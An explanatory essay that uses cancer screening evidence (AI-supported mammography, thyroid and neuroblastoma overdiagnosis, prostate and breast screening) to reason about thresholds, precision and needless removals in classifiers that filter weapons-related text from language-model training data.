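The second reader also finds cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes 69 cancers that radiologists found at screening although an AI system had not given them its top score. For 21 of these, only one of the two radiologists had asked for a consensus discussion. A programme with a single reader would probably have missed some of them.

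Double reading differs from the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, in which the second scorer scores only what the first has flagged. Such a filter can never catch more than its first stage does. Double reading gives every image two chances of being flagged, and the consensus meeting then removes many of the false alarms, so it can improve both sensitivity and precision. It takes much more work, because both readers examine every image.

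### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of that work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots in the higher-scoring images. Radiologists made every recall decision.

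The maker had set the scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms. In the trial only 7.2% got a 10, so a fixed cut-off flagged a different share of women in a new population.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the callbacks, the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

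| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In MASAI, radiologists using AI support found 76 more cancers with 7 more false positives, or about one extra false positive for every eleven extra cancers. The false positive count is uncertain, but even at the top of its confidence interval, 11% above standard reading, there would be about 84 extra false positives, or roughly one per extra cancer. Lowering the threshold for lung nodules produced more than a hundred per extra cancer. MASAI did better because AI support gave radiologists better information, which put them on a better ROC curve,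 while the 4 mm rule only moves along an existing one. Radiologists using AI support also did 44% fewer readings.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was at most 20% worse.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 (80%) with AI and 262 of 355 (74%) without. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, finding 76 more cancers at screening would have raised measured sensitivity to 78%. Some of those 76 might safely have been left until the next round, and a few might never have caused illness (overdiagnosis).

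The radiologists' judgement was essential to the low false positive rate. Calling back every woman with a score of 10 would have caused more than 3,300 false alarms instead of 772. The software flagged the highest-scoring 1.2% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 39% of them.

### Accuracy depends on the test cases

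A test's sensitivity and specificity change with the kinds of cases it is used on. This is called the spectrum effect, and it is separate from the effect of the base rate on precision.

Lung-RADS is an extreme example. *Comparison of different classification systems for pulmonary nodules* tested Lung-RADS on 7,781 nodules from several Chinese hospitals. The system caught 99.4% of the cancers among solid nodules, so a hospital that saw only those would have thought it almost perfect. It caught none of the 2,488 cancers among ground-glass nodules, the hazy kind for which it sets a much higher size limit. Its overall sensitivity was 57.5%, against 84.9% at the first scan in the American trial. The patients were also very different from a screening population, since about three quarters of the nodules were cancerous.

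Mammography software has a subtler version of the problem. In the Norwegian sample, the AI gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one product raised the corresponding figure for screen-detected cancers from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Cancers found at screening are by definition visible enough for a radiologist to spot, so a test set made only of those would make the software look much more sensitive than it is. It would also show an improvement in the newer version that did not extend to the cancers radiologists miss.

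A filter's test set can have the same problem. Suppose a developer collects harmful documents by searching for obvious keywords and measures how many a classifier flags. The measured recall will be high because the search left out documents that discuss the same material in unusual words or another language. Adding more documents from the same search won't help. The developer needs harmful examples found without the classifier or anything like it, and should report recall separately for each kind of example.

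The effect also applies to harmless documents, because the false positive rate on those that resemble the target is much higher than the average over the whole corpus.

### What a false alarm costs

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety, uncertainty, unnecessary invasive procedures and expense among the harms of false positives. Pinsky told AuntMinnie that invasive procedures on the lungs could be much more dangerous than a breast biopsy.

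The usual reply is that doctors re-examine the people they call back, which resolves most false positives. The lung trial supports this. Of the 17,053 false positives on CT with full records, 16,596 (97%) led to no invasive procedure. Often a further scan showed that the nodule had not changed. The other 457 led to surgery, a needle biopsy or a bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a tube into the airways. Complications followed 61 of the 17,053 false positives, and in 12 cases they were major.

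Re-examination also makes the 4 mm rule look less harmful. According to Imaging Technology News, Lung-RADS would have avoided about half of the false positives but only about a quarter of those that led to invasive tests. The small nodules that only the 4 mm rule flags are evidently less likely to lead to such tests. A quarter of 457 is about 114, so for each of the 86 extra cancers it found, the 4 mm rule led to between one and two invasive procedures and well over a hundred false alarms, most of which meant only another scan. Many patients would accept that trade-off, though they might refuse if each false alarm meant an operation.

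A flagged document is usually deleted without a second examination. If every positive scan in the lung trial had likewise led straight to surgery, surgeons would have operated about 27 times without finding cancer for each cancer they removed. Under Lung-RADS, they would have done so ten or eleven times.

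## Thyroid, childhood, prostate and breast cancer: correct detection without benefit

A screening test can correctly detect a cancer without benefiting the patient. Some tumours never grow, and others grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else before noticing them. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false positive, the cancer is real, and a pathologist would confirm it. The follow-up tests that rule out most false positives therefore don't prevent overdiagnosis, and the patient usually goes on to treatment.

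Doctors can almost never identify an overdiagnosed patient. If a surgeon removes a small tumour and the patient lives another thirty years, nobody can tell whether the operation saved her or the tumour would never have harmed her. Researchers therefore compare populations. If screening finds dangerous cancers early enough to matter, a screened population should have more early cancers at first, then fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths. If the extra cancers are harmless, the number of early cancers rises but the numbers of advanced cancers and deaths stay the same.

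### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, which began in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* describes the result, which Ahn, Kim and Welch published in 2014. Over two decades the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold, while the death rate stayed flat.

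Almost all the new cases were small papillary tumours, a common and usually very slow-growing kind. Doctors had many to find. Autopsy studies cited in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* show that about 10% of people die with a small papillary cancer they never knew about. In 2012, the peak year, Korean doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in only about 0.1% of adults.

*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) gives registry counts that show the rise was lopsided. Anaplastic cancer, a rare type, usually kills within months.

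| Cases diagnosed | 1999–2001 | 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All thyroid cancers | 11,023 | 128,909 |
| Papillary | 9,255 | 125,142 |
| Anaplastic | 127 | 181 |

The age-adjusted rate of anaplastic cancer did not change significantly. A real 14-fold increase in a dangerous disease would have increased deaths, even if some new cause had produced only papillary tumours.

Nearly all the Korean patients had treatment. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid from about two thirds of them, who then needed replacement hormones for life. Insurance claims for more than 15,000 patients showed that 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a calcium disorder that follows damage to neighbouring glands, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. About two in every 1,000 patients die from such operations, according to MinnPost (2014).

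*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that in 2012, per 100,000 Korean adults, 17.9 had one of those two complications after thyroid surgery and 0.9 died of thyroid cancer. We can roughly compare harm and benefit if we generously assume that screening halved deaths from thyroid cancer. About 20 people would still have had complications for each death prevented, though some of them would have needed surgery anyway.

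Diagnoses then fell almost as abruptly as they had risen. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, report that the rate fell from 91.9 cases per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015, then held steady. Oh and colleagues point out that the fall started before the public argument about overdiagnosis, which began in 2014 and which many people credit for the fall. They suspect the cause was a change in the threshold for biopsy, because a 2010 Korean guideline advised doctors not to perform needle biopsies on nodules smaller than 0.5 cm unless there were other signs of cancer. Their data can't show how much of the fall this caused.

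If screening had been preventing many deaths, the death rate should eventually have risen again. Earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that it kept falling through the late 2010s. Among patients, however, the thyroid cancer death rate rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years (one person followed for one year) for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

Much of that increase would have occurred even if the same number of people had died, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average. But the 45% fall in diagnoses would by itself raise the death rate among patients only 1.8-fold, and the rate rose 3.6-fold. Short follow-up may explain some of the rest, since the 2018 patients were followed for at most two years and people with advanced cancer tend to die early. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors have also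 begun to overlook some high-risk patients. They can't rule this out because their data don't include the stage of each tumour.

The earlier death rate was also not quite flat. Oh and colleagues find that it began to fall in 2002 among men and 2004 among women, and that cancers with distant spread began to decline in 2010. Screening or better treatment may therefore have prevented a few deaths, but most of the extra diagnoses would still not have been useful.

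### Neuroblastoma: better survival, the same number of deaths

Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, once looked like an ideal target for screening. About 90% of patients have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months. Japanese doctors began testing babies in the 1970s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) cites a study from Kyoto in which patients' survival rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

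A rise like that is possible even if screening saves nobody. Suppose 100 children have dangerous tumours and 17 survive. Screening then finds 200 more children with tumours that would have disappeared without treatment, and all of them survive. The survival rate rises from 17% to 72% (217 of 300), but the same 83 children die.

Two large studies therefore counted deaths in whole populations. Researchers in Quebec tested babies at three weeks and six months between 1989 and 1994, and compared them with children in parts of North America without screening. German researchers thought this might be too early and tested at about one year. They offered the test to 2.6 million children in six states and used 2.1 million in the other ten as controls. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reported the first German results, and *Neuroblastoma Screening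 at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reported the final ones. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reviews both studies, and the count of advanced cases in Quebec comes from *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma*.

| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 118, with 54.5 expected | 15.7 per 100,000 births among screened children, 9.3 among controls |
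| Advanced cases | 22 after the first birthday, with 14.4 expected | 3.7 per 100,000 screened children, 3.8 among controls |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 4.8 per 100,000 children, 3.3 to 5.3 in control areas | 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screening group, 3.8 among controls |

Both programmes found many more tumours, but neither reduced advanced disease or deaths. The apparent excess of advanced cases in Quebec is small enough to be due to chance.

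The German figures also show how easily detection counts can make a screening test wrongly appear to save lives. Screening found 149 children with neuroblastoma, of whom 3 had died by 2002. Another 55 children tested negative but were diagnosed later, and 14 of them died. The test caught 73% of the cancers, about the same sensitivity as standard double reading of mammograms in the MASAI trial. Only 2% of the children whose cancer it caught had died, compared with 25% of those whose cancer it missed.

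Schilling and colleagues estimated that the programme overdiagnosed 7 in every 100,000 children screened. It found about 10 cases per 100,000, so roughly 70% of its correct detections did not benefit the child. According to Woods, who led the Quebec study, most of the tumours that screening found would have regressed on their own or responded to mild treatment. The dangerous ones often released none of the chemicals that the urine test measured, grew too fast for a scheduled test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small. Lowering the test's threshold would not have helped with any of these. Japan, which had screened nationwide, stopped after the two studies.

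### Prostate cancer and active surveillance

Prostate screening does prevent some deaths, so the number of extra diagnoses matters more. The usual test measures the blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries either to a screening group, which was offered repeated PSA tests, or to a control group, which was not. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos, Mansson and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a median of 23 years, the screening group had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer than the control group.

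Screening reduced the absolute risk of dying from prostate cancer by 0.22 percentage points. *Twenty-Three-Year Follow-Up on European Randomized Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026) reports this as one death prevented for every 456 men invited, and one for every 12 extra men diagnosed. So for every 1,000 men invited, screening prevented about 2.2 deaths and led to about 26 extra diagnoses.

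For about 24 of those 26 men, the diagnosis did not prevent a death from prostate cancer within the follow-up. Some of them would have developed symptoms later, and early treatment may have spared others from living with advanced disease, so not all were overdiagnosed. The balance between extra diagnoses and prevented deaths has also improved since the 16-year results, because screening produces its extra diagnoses early and prevents deaths many years later. A short study therefore makes screening look worse than it is.

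Whether saving 2.2 lives justifies 26 diagnoses depends on what happens to the men afterwards. Surgery and radiotherapy can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Many men with low-risk tumours now choose active surveillance instead, in which doctors check the cancer regularly with PSA tests, scans and biopsies, and treat it only if it starts to look dangerous.

Doctors use the same approach for small thyroid cancers. According to *Active Surveillance in Early Thyroid Cancer*, patients qualify if the tumour is no more than 1 cm across, has not spread and is not close to the windpipe or the nerve that controls the voice. They have regular ultrasound scans and blood tests. Doctors usually consider the cancer to have progressed if the tumour grows by more than 3 mm or spreads to a lymph node.

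Active surveillance separates the threshold for finding a cancer from the threshold for treating it. Doctors don't have to know in advance which patients are overdiagnosed, because tumours that never progress don't reach the threshold for treatment. But patients still have to live with a cancer diagnosis, and many find that hard. When one New York hospital offered surveillance for small thyroid tumours, few patients accepted. Welch told The ASCO Post that he understood why, since it is always hard to hold back after telling someone they have cancer.

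### Why estimates for breast cancer disagree

Researchers have long disagreed about how common overdiagnosis is in breast screening. Published estimates range from 0% to 54%, according to *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022).

In 2012, the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening reviewed the evidence and estimated the effects of inviting 10,000 British women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50. Doctors would diagnose breast cancer in 681 of them, of whom 129 (19%) would be overdiagnosed. Screening would prevent 43 deaths, or one for every three women overdiagnosed.

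Ryser and colleagues put the figure at 15.4% for American women screened every two years from 50 to 74, with an uncertainty interval from 9.4% to 26.5%. This estimate can't be compared directly with the panel's 19%, even though 19% lies inside that interval, because the two are percentages of different things.

The panel divided the number of overdiagnosed cancers by all the cancers diagnosed in invited women during the screening years, while Ryser and colleagues divided it only by those that screening found. Suppose 100 invited women have breast cancer, screening found 60 of the cancers, and 19 women are overdiagnosed. All 19 must be among the 60, because a cancer that causes symptoms is by definition not overdiagnosed. The rate is 19% by the panel's definition and 32% by Ryser and colleagues' definition. The panel also calculated a rate of 11% from the same trials by including cancers diagnosed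 after screening stopped in the denominator.

The length of follow-up matters because of lead time, the interval between finding a cancer by screening and the point when symptoms would have revealed it. In a hypothetical town where 30 women a year develop symptoms of breast cancer, a ten-year screening programme that finds every cancer three years early would find the 300 cancers that would have caused symptoms during the programme, plus 90 that would have done so in the following three years. A researcher who stops counting when the programme ends would see 390 cancers instead of 300 and might conclude that the extra 90, or 23%, were overdiagnosed. But no new cancers would surface in the next three years, so the excess would disappear with longer follow-up, and none of the women was in fact overdiagnosed.

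The panel's excess incidence approach compares the number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups. It needs few assumptions about how tumours behave, but it requires long follow-up and a good unscreened group, which no longer exists once a country offers screening to everyone.

Ryser and colleagues used the other main approach, a statistical model of lead time. From the screening records of 35,986 women, including 718 with breast cancer, they estimated how long tumours stay detectable before causing symptoms (6.6 years on average) and what share never progress. They then used life tables to estimate the chance that a woman would die of something else first. The results of such a model depend on assumptions about tumours that can be wrong. When they assumed that every tumour eventually progresses, their estimate of overdiagnosis fell from 15.4% to 10.9%. Excess-incidence studies generally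 give higher figures than models do, and Ryser and colleagues think most of those studies overestimate.

Their model also separates two causes of overdiagnosis. Tumours that would never have progressed account for 6.1% of the cancers that screening finds. Another 9.3% would have progressed, but the woman would have died of an unrelated cause first. This second group grows with age, which is the main reason the overdiagnosis rate rises from 11.5% at a first screen at age 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at age 74. Whether a tumour is worth finding therefore depends on the woman's life expectancy as well as on the tumour.

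### Needless correct removal

Data filters can also make correct detections that bring no benefit. A *needless correct removal* is the removal of a harmful document that would not have changed the model. This can happen because the text the filter kept may contain the same fact, or because one document may be too little for the model to learn anything from.

An audit of removed documents cannot detect when correct removals bring no benefit. A reviewer who finds instructions for making a nerve agent will rightly approve their removal, just as a pathologist rightly confirms that a harmless tumor is cancer. In the earlier example of 20 web pages that explain the same dangerous step, a filter that removes 19 has 95% recall and may have perfect precision, but a model that can learn the step from one page will still learn it.

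The calculation behind a threshold changes if some of the harmful documents removed would not have affected the model. In the earlier comparison, the broad filter removed 15 more harmful documents than the narrow one and 300 more harmless ones, or 20 harmless documents for each harmful one. If only 5 of those 15 would have affected the model, the developer loses 60 harmless documents for each useful removal. The broad filter is then better only if keeping one of those 5 is more than 60 times as bad as losing a harmless document.

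The neuroblastoma results also suggest that the items a test catches most easily may matter least. A classifier probably does best on well-known material in familiar wording, because its training examples contain plenty of it. Copies of that material are also the most likely to survive elsewhere in the corpus. An obscure paper that describes the one missing step in unusual vocabulary is harder to catch and may have no copies.

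Even an accurate count of removals therefore can't measure a filter's benefit. The developer has to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, then compare what they can do, just as researchers compare deaths in screened and unscreened populations. The result can be surprising. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter left the model slightly better at weapons questions.

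A developer can train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without treatment. One pair of models may not be conclusive, because training runs differ by chance, and the cost usually limits such experiments to small models. The comparison also measures only the filter's overall effect. To learn whether removing one document was needless, the developer would have to restore it and train again, which isn't feasible for millions of documents.

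An overdiagnosed patient may lose her thyroid, whereas needlessly deleting an unwanted document does little damage unless it also contained useful text. The damage comes from losing the harmless documents that the filter removes at the same threshold, and from the developer's mistaken belief that the model is now safe.

The comparison with medicine fails most clearly because the value of removing one document, unlike that of treating one patient, depends on which others are removed. If the filter in the example also catches the twentieth page, the model can no longer learn the step, and the other 19 removals, needless until then, become necessary. Lowering the threshold in cancer screening tends to add overdiagnosis, as it did in Korea. Lowering a filter's threshold can instead make needless removals useful, if they were needless because other copies survived. If there were too few documents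 to matter in the first place, a lower threshold only removes more harmless text.

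## Weapons-related knowledge: two filters with very different thresholds

In August 2025, two teams published comparisons of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology text relevant to biological weapons, removing documents that their classifier scored above 0.0105. Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removing documents that scored above 0.939. In both cases, the filtered models scored lower on tests of weapons knowledge and about the same on most other tests. If the scores are read as probabilities, the first team deleted documents with a 98% chance of being harmless, while the second kept documents with a 90% chance of being harmful.

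### Models that differ only in their training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text (pretraining), then on 50 billion tokens that were half web text and half research papers, encyclopedia articles, exercises and similar material (annealing). One model trained on unfiltered data, and the others trained on data filtered with different degrees of strictness. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining data more than once, so that every model had the same amount of training.

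The team targeted a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which let them publish their results in detail. They measured the stand-in knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of virology, laboratory methods and related topics, written by subject experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

The test has a flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a second format, with 1,076 questions, that doesn't present the options side by side. The researchers check which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The "hazardous score" below is the average of the two formats.

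### What the blocklist removes on its own

O'Brien and colleagues could make their two-stage filter stricter by skipping the ModernBERT classifier and deleting everything the blocklist flagged, or more lenient by raising the classifier's threshold.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

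At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirms only about one in nine of the web documents that the blocklist flags (0.94 out of 8.42). In the annealing data, which contains far more science, it confirms more than one in five.

One in nine is a precision of 11%, much lower than the blocklist scored on either of its test sets.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.3% | 98.0% |
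| The same, plus labelled web pages | 44.0% | 98.2% |

The 58% is too high mainly because over 40% of the papers in that test set were on the target topics, whereas the share on the web is probably around 1%. Many of the remaining papers were ordinary biology, which the blocklist is especially likely to flag by mistake. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 53% on this set, compared with at most about 8.5% on the web. That difference alone would make the 58% too low, but the rarity of target documents on the web outweighs it.

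Another problem with the 44% is that it blends the blocklist's precision on papers with its precision on web pages, in proportions set by how many of each the team happened to include. The added web pages came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to flag all of them again. Llama, a language model from Meta, had judged 1,027 of them to be on target and 6,637 to be off target. Those 6,637 pages therefore counted as false positives and lowered precision from 58% to 44%.

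The web pages are more informative when considered alone. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged pages, most of them to train the classifier, and judged 11% to be on target. The classifier confirms about the same share, one in nine, at a threshold of 0.5. But it learned partly from Llama's labels, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama was also told to count borderline text as on target, so a stricter judge would probably find fewer on-target pages.

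The blocklist alone would remove about 34.5 million of the 410 million web documents. At a precision of 11%, more than 30 million of those would be false positives. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real corpus, but they say their filters likely have high false positive rates.

### How much each threshold lowered the score

O'Brien and colleagues chose a classifier threshold of 0.0105 for their main two-stage filter, which removed 4.96% of the annealing documents. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, reports that model's results in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a documentation page for the released models. The general score is the average of four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

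| Filter used in both training stages | Annealing documents removed | Hazardous score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |

The unfiltered model scores 14.7 points above chance. The filter with a threshold of 0.5 cuts that margin by 41%, the filter with a threshold of 0.0105 cuts it by 62%, and the blocklist alone cuts it by 67%. In pretraining, the blocklist removes nine times as many documents as the filter at 0.5 but lowers the hazardous score by 9.8 points instead of 6.0, so most of the benefit comes from a small share of the documents.

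Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 seems to have been worthwhile. It cut the hazardous score by a further 3.2 points, with drops in both question formats. The classifier rated every document between the two thresholds as more likely harmless than harmful, yet together they contained enough relevant biology to affect the score.

Deleting everything on the blocklist is harder to justify. It nearly doubled the number of annealing documents removed, for a gain of 0.6 points. That gain could easily be chance, because random variation on 868 questions can move a score by one or two points and each row of the table describes a single trained model. EleutherAI also tested models at the end of pretraining, before annealing. The model whose data was filtered with the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 scored 29.1%, and the one whose data was filtered with the blocklist alone scored 29.5%, so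 the extra deletions had no visible benefit.

The test may not reveal some differences between the strictest filters. In the second question format, the model trained on data filtered at the 0.0105 threshold scores 25.7%, barely above guessing. Once a model is at chance, removing more of the relevant material can't lower its score further, even if it retains knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

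The general scores are not good evidence that the filter at 0.0105 improved the model. Most of the variation comes from one of the four tests, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, so the score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. The average of the other three tests is between 58.3% and 59.2% for every model in the table.

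O'Brien and colleagues got their best general score, 57.9%, with a hazardous score of 30.4%, by using the blocklist alone in pretraining and the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 in annealing. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, they replaced the documents deleted from the annealing mix with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This is an easy way to reduce the damage from false positives, because the replacements are harmless documents that resemble the target, which a filter tends to remove by mistake.

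O'Brien and colleagues write in their plain-language account that these results made them think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their tests support this for general ability but are less informative about specialised biology, where most of the losses would be. They also warn in the paper that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

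A small random sample of the pages the classifier removed at a threshold of 0.0105 includes false positives such as a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news story about oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a set of French translation exercises. The classifier was trained only on English, which may be why it removed the translation exercises. Losing a few such pages hardly matters, but if a filter removes most pages that mention the pandemic, the model may learn too little about the pandemic's effects on sport, trade and schools.

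### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues compared six scorers: the fine-tuned small model, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fastText, a list of names associated with weapons, and two that score a document by how well a specialist weapons model predicts it relative to an ordinary model. These last two work because a model exposed to weapons text predicts similar text unusually well. One specialist was fine-tuned on harmful documents, and the other had some in its prompt.

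The researchers had no labelled documents to test the scorers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the model trained to help with any request wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test family that includes WMDP-Bio. A high F1 therefore shows that a scorer can tell two sets of AI-written exam answers apart.

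They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and repeated this at several thresholds. They drew each filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP questions, and harmless knowledge with prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology questions, where they expected an overly aggressive filter to do the most damage.

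Filtering with the fine-tuned small model at a threshold of 0.939 cut accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a reduction of one third. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score, so the 2.9-point drop is unlikely to be luck. No test on harmless subjects showed a significant drop, although the mathematics results were noisy enough to hide a small one.

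This reduction is smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved, but the two can't be compared directly. The models and training data differed, and Chen and colleagues covered four kinds of weapon instead of one. They also don't mention removing questions that a model can answer without the relevant knowledge. Filtering can't do much to stop a model from earning points by picking the longest answer, so such questions may make a filter look less effective than it is.

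### Why the best scorer made a worse second stage

The large prompted model had the highest F1, but a filter that lowered the weapons score on its own slightly raised it when this model was added as a second step. Besides the mismatch between AI-written test documents and real web pages, Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that harm is too nuanced to define in written instructions, so a model that learns from labelled examples has an advantage.

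The second scorer's position also matters, because if it reviews only what the first scorer has flagged, every harmful document it wrongly clears goes back into the corpus. Suppose the first scorer flags 1,000 documents, of which 600 are harmful. A second scorer that recognises 95% of harmful documents would return 30 of them to the corpus. If it recognised only half of the harmful documents on real web pages, it would return 300.

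F1 on a broad test set is weak evidence of how well a scorer will work as a second stage. The test set contained many harmless documents that were easy to recognise, while a second stage receives only documents that another model has already flagged. A scorer can perform best across all documents and still be poor at separating the hard cases, which is another instance of the spectrum effect.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their second-stage classifier for those cases. Nearly 60,000 of its training examples were web pages that the blocklist had flagged, the kind of document it would later classify. A developer who adds a second stage should do the same, and should measure its recall on the harmful documents that reach it.

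None of this fully explains why the weapons score rose. A filter that removes little of the relevant material should leave the score roughly unchanged, and the small increase may be chance. Chen and colleagues also tried flagging documents that either the small model or the list of names picked out. This could only increase the number of documents removed, and it did not consistently improve the balance between safety and usefulness. They think the small model was already flagging most of the documents that contained those names.

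### What the two thresholds seem to imply about costs

By the cost rule, a threshold $t$ on a calibrated score implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a wrongful removal. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 gives 0.9895/0.0105, so they would seem to consider a miss about 94 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 gives 0.061/0.939, or about 0.065, so they would seem to consider a wrongful removal about 15 times as bad as a miss.

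The two ratios differ by a factor of about 1,450. Two teams of safety researchers with nearly the same aim probably don't disagree that much about the value of a biology paper. A company trying to keep weapons knowledge out of its models is also unlikely to care more about losing a harmless web page than about keeping a harmful one.

The more likely explanation is that neither score is a probability. Both classifiers learned from labelled examples in a different mix from the corpus, and correcting for that difference changes the answer greatly.

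In O'Brien and colleagues' training set, 34% of the documents were on target, compared with about 11% of the flagged web pages that the classifier had to score. Adjusting for that difference, the odds that a document with a score of 0.0105 is on target are about 1 to 380. Using that score as the threshold therefore implies that missing an on-target document is about 380 times as bad as removing an off-target one, up from 94 times before the adjustment.

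The proportion of harmful examples in the training data for Anthropic's classifier is not public, so we have to guess it to apply the same correction. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, compared with 0.1% of the corpus. A score of 0.939 means odds of about 15 to 1 in the training data, which become odds of 1 to 65 in the corpus. Only about 1.5% of the documents with that score would then be harmful, and using this score as the threshold would mean treating a miss as 65 times worse than a wrongful removal.

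| | Threshold | Cost ratio if the score were a probability | Cost ratio after correcting for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.0105 | 94 | about 380 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.939 | 0.065 | about 65, with guessed inputs |

The corrected figures aren't reliable either, because harmless web pages may not look like the harmless training examples. The correction also leaves out the effect of splitting documents into chunks. O'Brien and colleagues remove a document if any chunk exceeds the threshold, so 0.0105 is a cut-off for the highest-scoring chunk. If each chunk of a harmless document independently had a 1% chance of exceeding it, a document with 20 chunks would have about an 18% chance of removal.

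The table shows that readers can infer almost nothing about a developer's caution from a raw threshold. A developer who sets a filter's threshold at 0.939 may be nearly as willing to delete harmless text as one who sets it at 0.0105.

A developer could find out what a threshold implies by labeling a few hundred documents that score close to it. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the threshold implies that keeping a harmful document is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless one. If 1 in 20 is harmful, it implies 19 times as bad. A sample of 300 would contain about 3 harmful documents in the first case and 15 in the second, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. Labeling the sample costs far less than training a model.

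### How the teams really chose

Neither team used a cost ratio to set its threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They wanted to err on the side of removing too much, and deliberately avoided tuning the threshold further because one tuned for the best test results might do well partly by chance.

The 5% removal budget, like any removal budget, does not depend on the base rate of on-target documents. About 2% of the annealing data scores above 0.5. If those documents are roughly the ones on target, well over half of what the filter removed at a threshold of 0.0105 was off target.

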